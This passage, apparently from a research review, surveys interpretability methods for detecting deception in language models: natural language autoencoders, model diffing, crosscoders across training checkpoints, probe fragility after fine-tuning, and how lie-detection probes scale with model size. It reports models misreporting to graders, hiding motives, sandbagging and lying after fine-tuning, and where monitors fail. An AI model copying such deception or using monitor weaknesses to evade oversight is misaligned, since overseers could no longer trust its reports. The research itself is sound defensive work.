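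*How to train your model organism* (2026), which studies medical models, also favours preference training, but it advises against mixing in chat data and recommends moving the fine-tuned weights partway back towards the original model's instead. Researchers therefore don't yet agree on how to make a model organism realistic.

Models that show a quirk equally often can differ greatly in readability depending on how they were trained, which complicates any comparison of model sizes. Suppose researchers train a small and a large model to lie and find the lie easier to read in the small one. The cause could be size or the training method. Using the same method for both may not rule out the second explanation, because in the *Lottery* experiments, the methods that produced the most readable organisms sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma.

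### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English text where an SAE uses latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

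This reward does not depend on whether the text is true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true.

The researchers also used NLAs to study apparent deception that nobody had deliberately introduced. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model never mentioned this in anything it wrote.

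In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the mismatch as it answered but had not planned to deceive. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole reply would lose this timing information.

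Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its replies, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind its odd habits. Auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

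The auditor still usually failed, and the result depended on which layer the NLA read. Text from an NLA that read activations just before the middle of the model described the hidden motive. Text from NLAs that read activations two-thirds of the way through described specific habits but not the motive. This is another reason to check several layers before concluding that a model lacks a deceptive motive.

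### Could words serve as a common vocabulary?

English descriptions could make it easier to compare models with different widths, layers or tokens. For example, researchers could give two models the same reason to lie and count how often the descriptions for each mention concealment.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, came close to such a comparison. They used NLAs for four models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had 20 taboo versions, one for each of the same 20 secret words. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from a taboo version's and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The verbalizer's descriptions named the secret word for most of the taboo versions, even though the prompts never mentioned it.

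Recovery did not rise steadily with model size. At the most informative token, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But each model had its own NLA, so the differences may come from the NLAs. Some words also came up regardless of the secret, such as "book", which the descriptions mentioned frequently for all the organisms, so a match on that word means little. If the descriptions habitually mentioned deception, that would be harder to detect, because researchers don't have 19 other organisms with known secrets to compare.

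Another risk is that a verbalizer infers the surrounding text from the activation and describes only that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the conversation alone is enough to solve existing benchmarks for such tools, and that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's. It also cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without capturing the property a researcher cares about.

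The text seems to carry its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not relying on a private code. They also edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words, then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited versions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

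A similar experiment could test whether the vocabulary is shared. Researchers could take a description of a small model's activation during a lie, pass it through a large model's reconstructor, and steer the large model with the result. If this reliably made the large model lie in the same way, the description would have carried causally relevant information from one model to the other. That result would not prove that both models normally use the same mechanism.

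Comparing checkpoints might also require more than one NLA. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B mostly still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, but not on a coding version trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens. When they compared methods on three cases of emergent misalignment, the simpler ADL scored highest on average, at 3.55 out of 5. Activation oracles scored 3.18, NLAs 2.67, and an agent that could only question the models 1.80.

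### Do the tools help an auditor?

A tool can reveal the right information without helping an investigator reach the right conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained further to avoid confessing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

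The agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another language model to write many opening passages and had the target model continue them, without examining the target model's internals.

The effect of white-box tools, which read or change activations, depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were then trained to give replies that did not reveal it. On these models, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools. When the training also penalised replies that revealed the behaviour, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

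In some cases the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAE latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools created false leads. Steering a target model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such tools better.

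None of the five white-box tools compared the target with its original version, so these results aren't direct evidence against model diffing. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that activation oracles and a word-based readout both worked better with such a comparison, at least when there was a clear signal. Still, looking inside the models may not always be necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two models' behaviour differed did about as well as an SAE-based method. For deception, looking inside should help most when two models give the same answers for different reasons, but few of these tests cover that case.

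## Can a feature be followed from one training checkpoint to the next?

The model-diffing studies above compare a model before and after fine-tuning. With more checkpoints, researchers can also estimate when a feature appeared and whether it lasted. The main studies of this kind concern grammar and simple facts, not deception. They show that a feature can be followed across checkpoints, but also that researchers can easily misdate a change or mistake a probe's failure for a change in the model.

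### One latent, many checkpoints

In principle, a crosscoder can cover many checkpoints as easily as two models. Each latent has a separate vector at every checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present. If a latent's vectors at four successive checkpoints have lengths 0.01, 0.2, 1 and 0.9, the feature was almost absent at the first, had begun to form by the second, and was fully developed by the third. The angle between two of the latent's vectors shows how much the feature's direction changed between those checkpoints.

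Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained such crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from random weights to the final training step (143,000). In these crosscoders, a latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its strength multiplied by the length of its direction at that checkpoint exceeds a learned threshold. If the latent above has a strength of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, the products are 0.02, 0.4, 2 and 1.8, so it is active only at the last two checkpoints. To check that length is a fair measure, they trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

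Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random weights and gradually faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and then lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because 11 of Pythia's 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in only 66% of the checkpoints.

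Around step 1,000, most features also turned so sharply that their old and new directions were almost perpendicular. A probe trained before then would probably be useless afterwards, even for a feature that the model kept. After step 1,000, the directions turned much more slowly.

Simple features tended to come first. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while latents that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. However, across 100 latents, the correlation between complexity, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4, and the time of peak was only 0.31. *Sparse features through time*, which matched separate SAEs across checkpoints of Pythia-70M, also found that simpler features came first, and suggested looking for deceptive capabilities in future work. The 0.31 correlation is too weak to predict when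 deception features form, though they might be expected to form late.

Ge and colleagues also found that some features replaced others during training. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Latents for plural nouns became important first, followed by latents that mark the intervening phrase or its end. Three of the later latents were each the largest contributor to the correct verb at different points in training. A model can therefore keep doing the same task while the features it uses change.

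### Measuring what a feature contributes

A latent can have a long direction without affecting the model's answers. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each latent contributed to subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about one billion parameters, and chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had shifted. The Pythia checkpoints were taken after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

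Their measure starts from the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. Suppose the model gives the right verb, "are", a probability of 0.6 and the wrong verb, "is", 0.3. The difference is log 0.3 − log 0.6, or about −0.69. If setting the latent to zero gives both verbs a probability of 0.45, the difference becomes 0, and the latent's effect is the change of 0.69. The researchers express the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total across checkpoints, so effects of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 at three checkpoints would give shares of 10%, 60% and 30%.

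The table gives these shares for four latents from a crosscoder trained on three Pythia checkpoints.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The shares ignore whether an effect helped or hurt, so a latent that helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another would look shared. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients, because removing every latent in turn would take too long. When they removed the most important latents one at a time in Pythia, the results had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the estimated shares, compared with 0.79 for the relative lengths of the latents' directions. Relative length is a reasonable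 guide to what a model uses, but a less accurate one than the estimated shares.

The third latent in the table, number 10523, gives an example of a full trace. It responds to words such as "people", "students" and "bloggers", and one of the passages that activated it most began "Most older scientists said". After 1 billion tokens it had almost no effect on agreement. Its effect was largest after 4 billion tokens, by which time the model was usually choosing the right verb. By the end of training the effect had fallen by more than half, although accuracy had barely changed. This suggests that the model learned a general feature for groups of people and later relied on other features as well.

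The same paper's two-checkpoint crosscoders support only the second half of that account. In the comparison between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a latent for plural groups of people had 63% of its effect at the earlier checkpoint and 37% at the later one, which is similar to the table. But in the comparison between 1 billion and 4 billion, a latent with nearly the same description had its whole effect at 1 billion tokens, when latent 10523 had almost none. The model may have replaced one feature for people with another, or the crosscoder may have split a single feature in two, since it was trained with the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues found can cause such splits. A feature that seems to appear during training therefore needs the same checks as a latent that seems exclusive to one model in a comparison of base and chat models.

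Crosscoders may also be worse at capturing what a model learns late. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.54 at the last. Part of the difference arises because the earliest checkpoint already predicted text badly, but the crosscoder could still miss a feature that appears only near the end of training.

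In BLOOM, some features merged during training. An early checkpoint had a latent for the main verb that responded only to English, while later checkpoints had more latents that worked across several languages. The ten most important latents for each language also overlapped more by the end of training, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Counting the important latents that different kinds of lie share at each checkpoint could similarly show whether their separate signals merge into a general one.

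### When does a model begin to encode truth?

Many lie detectors probably depend on a representation of truth, which is different from a representation of lying. The truth representation comes from the model's training, not from the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes perfectly separated true from false statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B, but had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random.

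Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a text predictor may learn to represent truth because false statements tend to occur together, so recognising one can help it predict the next statement. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance.

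Researchers tested the idea by training a one-layer model on pairs of facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. Both answers were true in 99% of the examples and random in the rest. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the true answers and predicted the true second answer even when the first was false. A linear probe could not distinguish true examples from false ones until about batch 7,500, when a linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model began assigning the memorised answer a lower probability after a false one.

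In simplified form, the mechanism compares the model's predicted answer with the answer in the text by adding a vector for the first and subtracting a vector for the second. If "Paris" is (1, 0) and "Rome" is (0, 1), then "The capital of France is Paris" gives (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), while "The capital of France is Rome" gives (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). False statements therefore produce longer vectors. The model then rescales its activations to a standard length, which converts the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

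Small transformers with more layers went through the same two phases on sentences about real facts. Llama-3-8B also behaved as the theory predicts. Putting two false sentences before a statement, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely, and steering with the truth direction made it more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible way for a truth encoding to develop, and the batch numbers from a toy model are of little use for predicting when one would appear in a large model.

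If real models also learn facts before they develop a general signal for falsehood, then for part of training they can name the capital of France but lack that signal. A lie detector that relied on it would fail on checkpoints from that period, regardless of the model's behavior. The theory also describes a signal for whether the surrounding text is reliable, which could be fully formed in a model that has never behaved deceptively.

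### Readable before it reaches the output

A model's activations can contain the information needed for a task before the model starts giving right answers, which is when researchers often date the capability. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. By step 512 of training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between the singular and plural verb at chance.

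The readout was still developing. He and colleagues tracked it with a crosscoder that takes the matrix's weights at 32 checkpoints as input, instead of activations, and found that it reorganised between about steps 512 and 1,600. This overlaps with when Ge and colleagues saw features change direction. To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a faster readout, the gap between the probe and the output closed sooner, but the models ended up almost equally good at prediction. The step at which a behaviour appears can therefore depend on a training setting that has little effect on the finished model.

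This lag is largest early in pretraining, so it probably matters little for a behaviour that develops during later training. But a different gap, between what a probe can read from the model and what the model answers, can grow as training continues. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one name. With six pairs, random guessing among the listed tasks is right 17% of the time. Over the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, a probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's accuracy reached only 61%. At the final checkpoint, the probe found the right task in 95% of the cases that the model got wrong. In separate measurements, the 160- and 410-million-parameter models never developed a clearly readable signal.

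The evidence from OLMo-2 is weaker. Probe accuracy rose during training in the 1B and 13B models but showed no trend in the 7B model, which had only six checkpoints. The release does not include the code that produced these results.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also checked whether steering could correct the mistakes. They steered towards the right answer, towards the probe's answer, and, for comparison, in a random direction. The table gives the share of Pythia-1.4B's mistakes that each kind of steering corrected.

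| Training step | Towards the right answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

So the model already responded to steering towards the right answer by step 8,000. The later improvement in the middle column may come mainly from the probe selecting the right target more often, but the layer also differed between checkpoints, and the saved results aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

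These were ordinary mistakes, yet they produced the pattern researchers look for in a lie, where the activations indicate one answer and the model gives another. A gap between a probe and an output is therefore not evidence of deception by itself. It also does not show that the model lost or suppressed the information before answering. On the mistakes at the final checkpoint, a decoder that read the model's scores for the candidate answers did about as well as one that read its last activation, although both did badly on this harder test. The scores can contain information about the right answer even when a wrong answer scores highest.

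### Which updates break a probe?

Developers also keep changing models after pretraining. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The study made 2,520 comparisons across six layers and repeated training runs.

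| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes whose AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the added LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, but the probes' subject mattered. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 21% for high-stakes situations. The most stable probe, which distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, had large drops in 8%. It stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was about refusals, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe related to it. None of the four probes was for deception, and the range from 8% to 57% is too wide to guess where a deception probe would fall.

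Duan found that probes retrained on the updated model regained a median of 98% of the lost accuracy in the 42 cases tested. Duan also repaired probes without using labels, by running the same prompts through the original and updated models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the original probe. Of 216 probes, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

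A probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, but typical results were much better. The best repaired probes for personal information scored about 0.86, the same as before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

### A stale probe or a changed mechanism?

A probe has gone stale if the signal is still in the activations but no longer lies along the probe's direction. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and lies differ from honest replies only in the first number before an update and only in the second afterwards. A frozen probe that uses the first number drops to chance accuracy, while a retrained one works perfectly. The model's later layers may have adjusted to the new direction, so that the model still uses the signal exactly as before.

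Duan's label-free repair helps identify this case. Its map is fitted to unlabelled prompts, without information about what the probe detects. If the map still restores the probe, the signal has probably moved along with much of the model's activation space. If only retraining the probe helps, the signal may have moved relative to the rest of that space, which would be a better reason to suspect a change specific to that behaviour.

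Retraining a probe sometimes recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo-3-7B through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 79%, so about half of the decline remained after retraining. They caution that these figures don't distinguish a change of direction from a loss of information.

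Conversely, a probe can keep working after the mechanism has changed. In the agreement example from Ge and colleagues, a probe for plural subjects could stay accurate throughout, even as different latents came to determine the verb. Likewise, a deception probe could keep detecting that a model had been told to lie while the computation that produced the lie changed completely. To detect such a change, researchers would have to measure which latents affect the answer at each checkpoint, as Bayazit and colleagues did, or steer every checkpoint and compare the effects.

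### Following deception through training

None of these studies tracks deception through a model's checkpoints. The two crosscoder studies measured grammar, and Ravulapalli and Chadha measured mistakes. Anthropic's stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents came closer, but it compared the start and end points of a planted behaviour instead of following its development.

Pretraining checkpoints are the easiest to obtain. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for instance, used 37 checkpoints from the start of OLMo-2 1B's training, spaced 1,000 steps apart. Small models that have only learned to predict text are poor subjects for research on strategic lying, but their checkpoints could show when components of it form, such as an encoding of truth or a feature that represents instructions to pretend.

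Post-training checkpoints seem more promising, because models learn to behave as assistants during post-training. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the base model and one from each of three post-training stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example replies, cut the model's mistakes from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and raised the probe's accuracy from 79% to 95%. The two later stages changed little. Researchers could give the same four checkpoints identical reasons to lie and test both a frozen probe and a retrained one on each.

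As with models of different sizes, researchers would need questions that every checkpoint answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. This requirement excludes checkpoints from before the model learned the answers, though some of the features behind its later lies may have formed during that period.

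## Does deception become easier to read in larger models?

Researchers can compare models of different sizes the same way they compare checkpoints, by training a native probe on each one. The models' axes don't have to match, because no probe direction is reused across models. If the probes score higher on the larger models, the deception signal is easier to read in them.

Most studies find that deception becomes easier to read in larger models, both for false statements in text and for lies that a prompt encourages. There is much less evidence about lies that come from fine-tuning. The main tests all use models with 27 billion parameters, and two research groups disagree about how readable these lies are.

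### A power law for probe error

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made the most systematic measurements, using 20 base models from five families. One of their datasets pairs factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as one that correctly places Bruce Darnell in the US Army and one that places him in the Marine Corps. Their main probe combines activations from every layer and scores every token. Its error is E = 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for perfect separation.

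On the seven Qwen2.5 models, with a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. When both axes are logarithmic, the seven errors lie close to a straight line:

log E = log A − α log N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Removing the logarithms gives a power law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Between the two end points, the error shrank by a factor of 3.2 while the model grew by a factor of 147, so α is roughly log 3.2 / log 147, or 0.23. A fit to all seven models gives α = 0.22 and A = 0.15, where A is the predicted error at one billion parameters. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86.

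The models sold as 7B and 72B have 7.6 and 72.7 billion parameters, so the law predicts

E(7.6) = 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22) ≈ 0.096

E(72.7) = 0.15 × 72.7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.058

The measured error at 72B was 0.056. At 7B it was slightly above 0.10, a little worse than predicted. The law predicts AUROC to within about 0.01 at both sizes.

The law also helped predict the error of larger models. When Wu and Wei fitted it to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, 68% of its predictions for the 32B and 72B models were within 0.02 of the measured error. Assuming that the larger models would have the same error as the 3B model was this accurate only 23% of the time.

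Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. In one of the six pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, the larger model had the higher error. The slope became stable only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

The slope also varies between families. Halving the error requires doubling N^α, so the last column gives 2^(1/α), the factor by which model size would have to grow.

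| Family | Models tested | Each doubling multiplies the error by | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 6-fold |
| Gemma 4 | 4, up to 31B | 0.79 | 8-fold |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 25-fold |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 54-fold |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | about 800-fold |

The slopes in the last two rows are uncertain because they are based on so few model sizes. Small groups of Qwen2.5 models of neighbouring sizes gave slopes just as shallow, so OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 may not really differ from Qwen2.5.

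The error also depends on the number of labelled examples. It is 0.5 with no examples and falls towards the value that the size law predicts as the researchers add more. The 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to that value, while the 72B model needed 240. The number of labels needed generally falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs half as many.

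Having too few labelled examples can make a weak signal look absent. With only 240 examples, the 72B model's probe would be halfway to its lowest error, with an AUROC of about 0.72. The 0.5B model's probe would be about 3% of the way to its own lowest error, with an AUROC of 0.51. The small model would seem to have no signal, although a probe trained on a million labels reaches an AUROC of 0.82 on it.

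### More knowledge or a clearer signal?

In these experiments, the models read statements that someone else had written, and the probe classified the statements as true or false. Nobody was lying, so the results concern how models represent truth rather than how they represent lying.

Even for false sentences, the trend may reflect knowledge more than readability. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, and the probe gives 1 to every falsehood it recognises, 0 to every truth it recognises, and 0.5 to everything unfamiliar. A random false statement and a random true one then tie only if both are unfamiliar, which has a probability of (1 − k)². A tie counts as half an error, so

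E = (1 − k)² / 2

An error of 0.18 corresponds to k = 0.40, and an error of 0.056 to k = 0.67. In this simplified case, the only difference is that the large model encodes more facts, and falsehoods that both models represent as false are equally readable in both.

Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset partly controls for this. In each example, a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees in fixed words, such as "Yes, that's right." The probe has to detect whether the claim was false. The researchers kept only facts for which the assistant version of the 0.5B model had accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. The probe's error still fell with model size, and faster than before. Each doubling in size multiplied it by 0.75. However, a model that answered at random would pass this test a quarter of the time, so the smallest model may have judged some of these facts correctly by chance.

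Width is another possible cause. Larger models have wider activations, which may leave more room between features and reduce interference. When Wu and Wei compared models across families, width predicted the errors on factual statements slightly better than parameter count did. Replacing a linear probe with a small neural network on the same activations made almost no difference, so the small models' errors don't seem to come from the probe being too simple.

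How easily deception can be read also depends on a model's stage of training. Wu and Wei used a simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, and found that its error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model. On OLMo-3 32B, the error was 0.103 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.072 in the finished model. The unfinished 32B model was therefore about as readable as the finished 7B one. Fine-tuning the 7B model on example replies lowered the error further, to about 0.096, and later post-training changed it little. Comparisons between sizes can therefore mislead if the models are at different stages of training.

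### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues studied lies that models generated themselves. They gave trivia questions to 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They paired each question with one of 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure or roleplay. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

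They compared four detectors:

- The standard probe described earlier averages its scores over the reply.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes or no. Its training examples include liars that confess and liars that deny it, so it can't rely on the answer alone.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer. It doesn't read activations.
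- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt.

All four tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Capability here means a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which does not always rise with size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 14, while the much smaller but newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 27. The standard probe also did better on the Qwen model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.89 compared with 0.84 on the Llama model.

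Within a family, the trend can depend on the detector. The table gives balanced accuracy for two series from the same tests.

| Model | Standard probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |

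In Gemma 4, lies become easier to detect with model size when measured by the standard probe, but the Did-You-Lie probe shows no such trend and performs worst on the largest model. Some of this variation may come from the cut-offs, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, would show whether the ranking of lies also changed.

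A simpler explanation for the judge's trend is whether the model writes out its reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and the older Gemma models, which don't, and at least 0.74 on all the others.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models showed less undetected deception after training with lie detectors. A probe flagged suspicious replies for a trusted reviewer, while a cheaper reviewer that was easier to fool handled the rest. The model then trained on the reviewers' preferences. With the probe set to catch 99% of deceptive replies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 models showed a similar but noisier decline.

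Even 14% is far more than the 1% that the probe was set to miss, so it evidently missed the trained models' lies more often than the original models' lies. The result therefore reflects how each model responded to training as well as how readable its lies were. The lies could also be identified from the conversation text, so detecting a contradiction may have been enough for the probe to flag them.

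### Lies that come from fine-tuning

A lie from fine-tuning is a harder test because no prompt tells the model to deceive. Researchers also need evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little such evidence for most, so they built 13 of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some assume every user is a woman, or every user is a man. Others invent academic citations or deliberately get maths questions wrong when the user writes in English. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

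To create an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and collected the model's replies and reasoning under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to these examples, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on them without the prompt.

They then checked the model organisms' beliefs in two ways. They discarded any test reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. In one reply that passed, the model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, then said it had no information about the user's gender. But the training examples included such reasoning, so a model might have learned to reproduce it without holding the belief.

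The other check therefore tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" is spelled differently for male and female speakers. On tasks like this, the gender organisms assumed the intended gender 60% of the time on average for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for a male-gender organism from Liars' Bench. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

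The detectors had to distinguish the organisms' false denials from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age. The researchers trained each detector separately on each organism, so they are native probes. The table compares their median scores with those for prompted lies in the original models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
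|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because it could read the reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies with visible evidence there.

The standard probe's balanced accuracy was almost at chance, but its AUROC was well above chance, so part of its failure comes from where the cut-off was set.

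Prompted and trained lies also differed in subject, so Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender organisms without fine-tuning it. The standard probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it performed poorly on this kind of lie whether the lie was prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. The test covered only one behaviour in one model.

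The Did-You-Lie probe may also depend on how well a model can answer questions about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models 11 questions about sandbagging, Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on 6 and Llama-3.3-70B on 3, while Gemma 3 27B and two GPT-OSS models never did. If more capable models know themselves better, a probe that relies on a follow-up question could work better on them even if the signal in the original lie stayed the same.

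### Falsehoods that a transcript can't reveal

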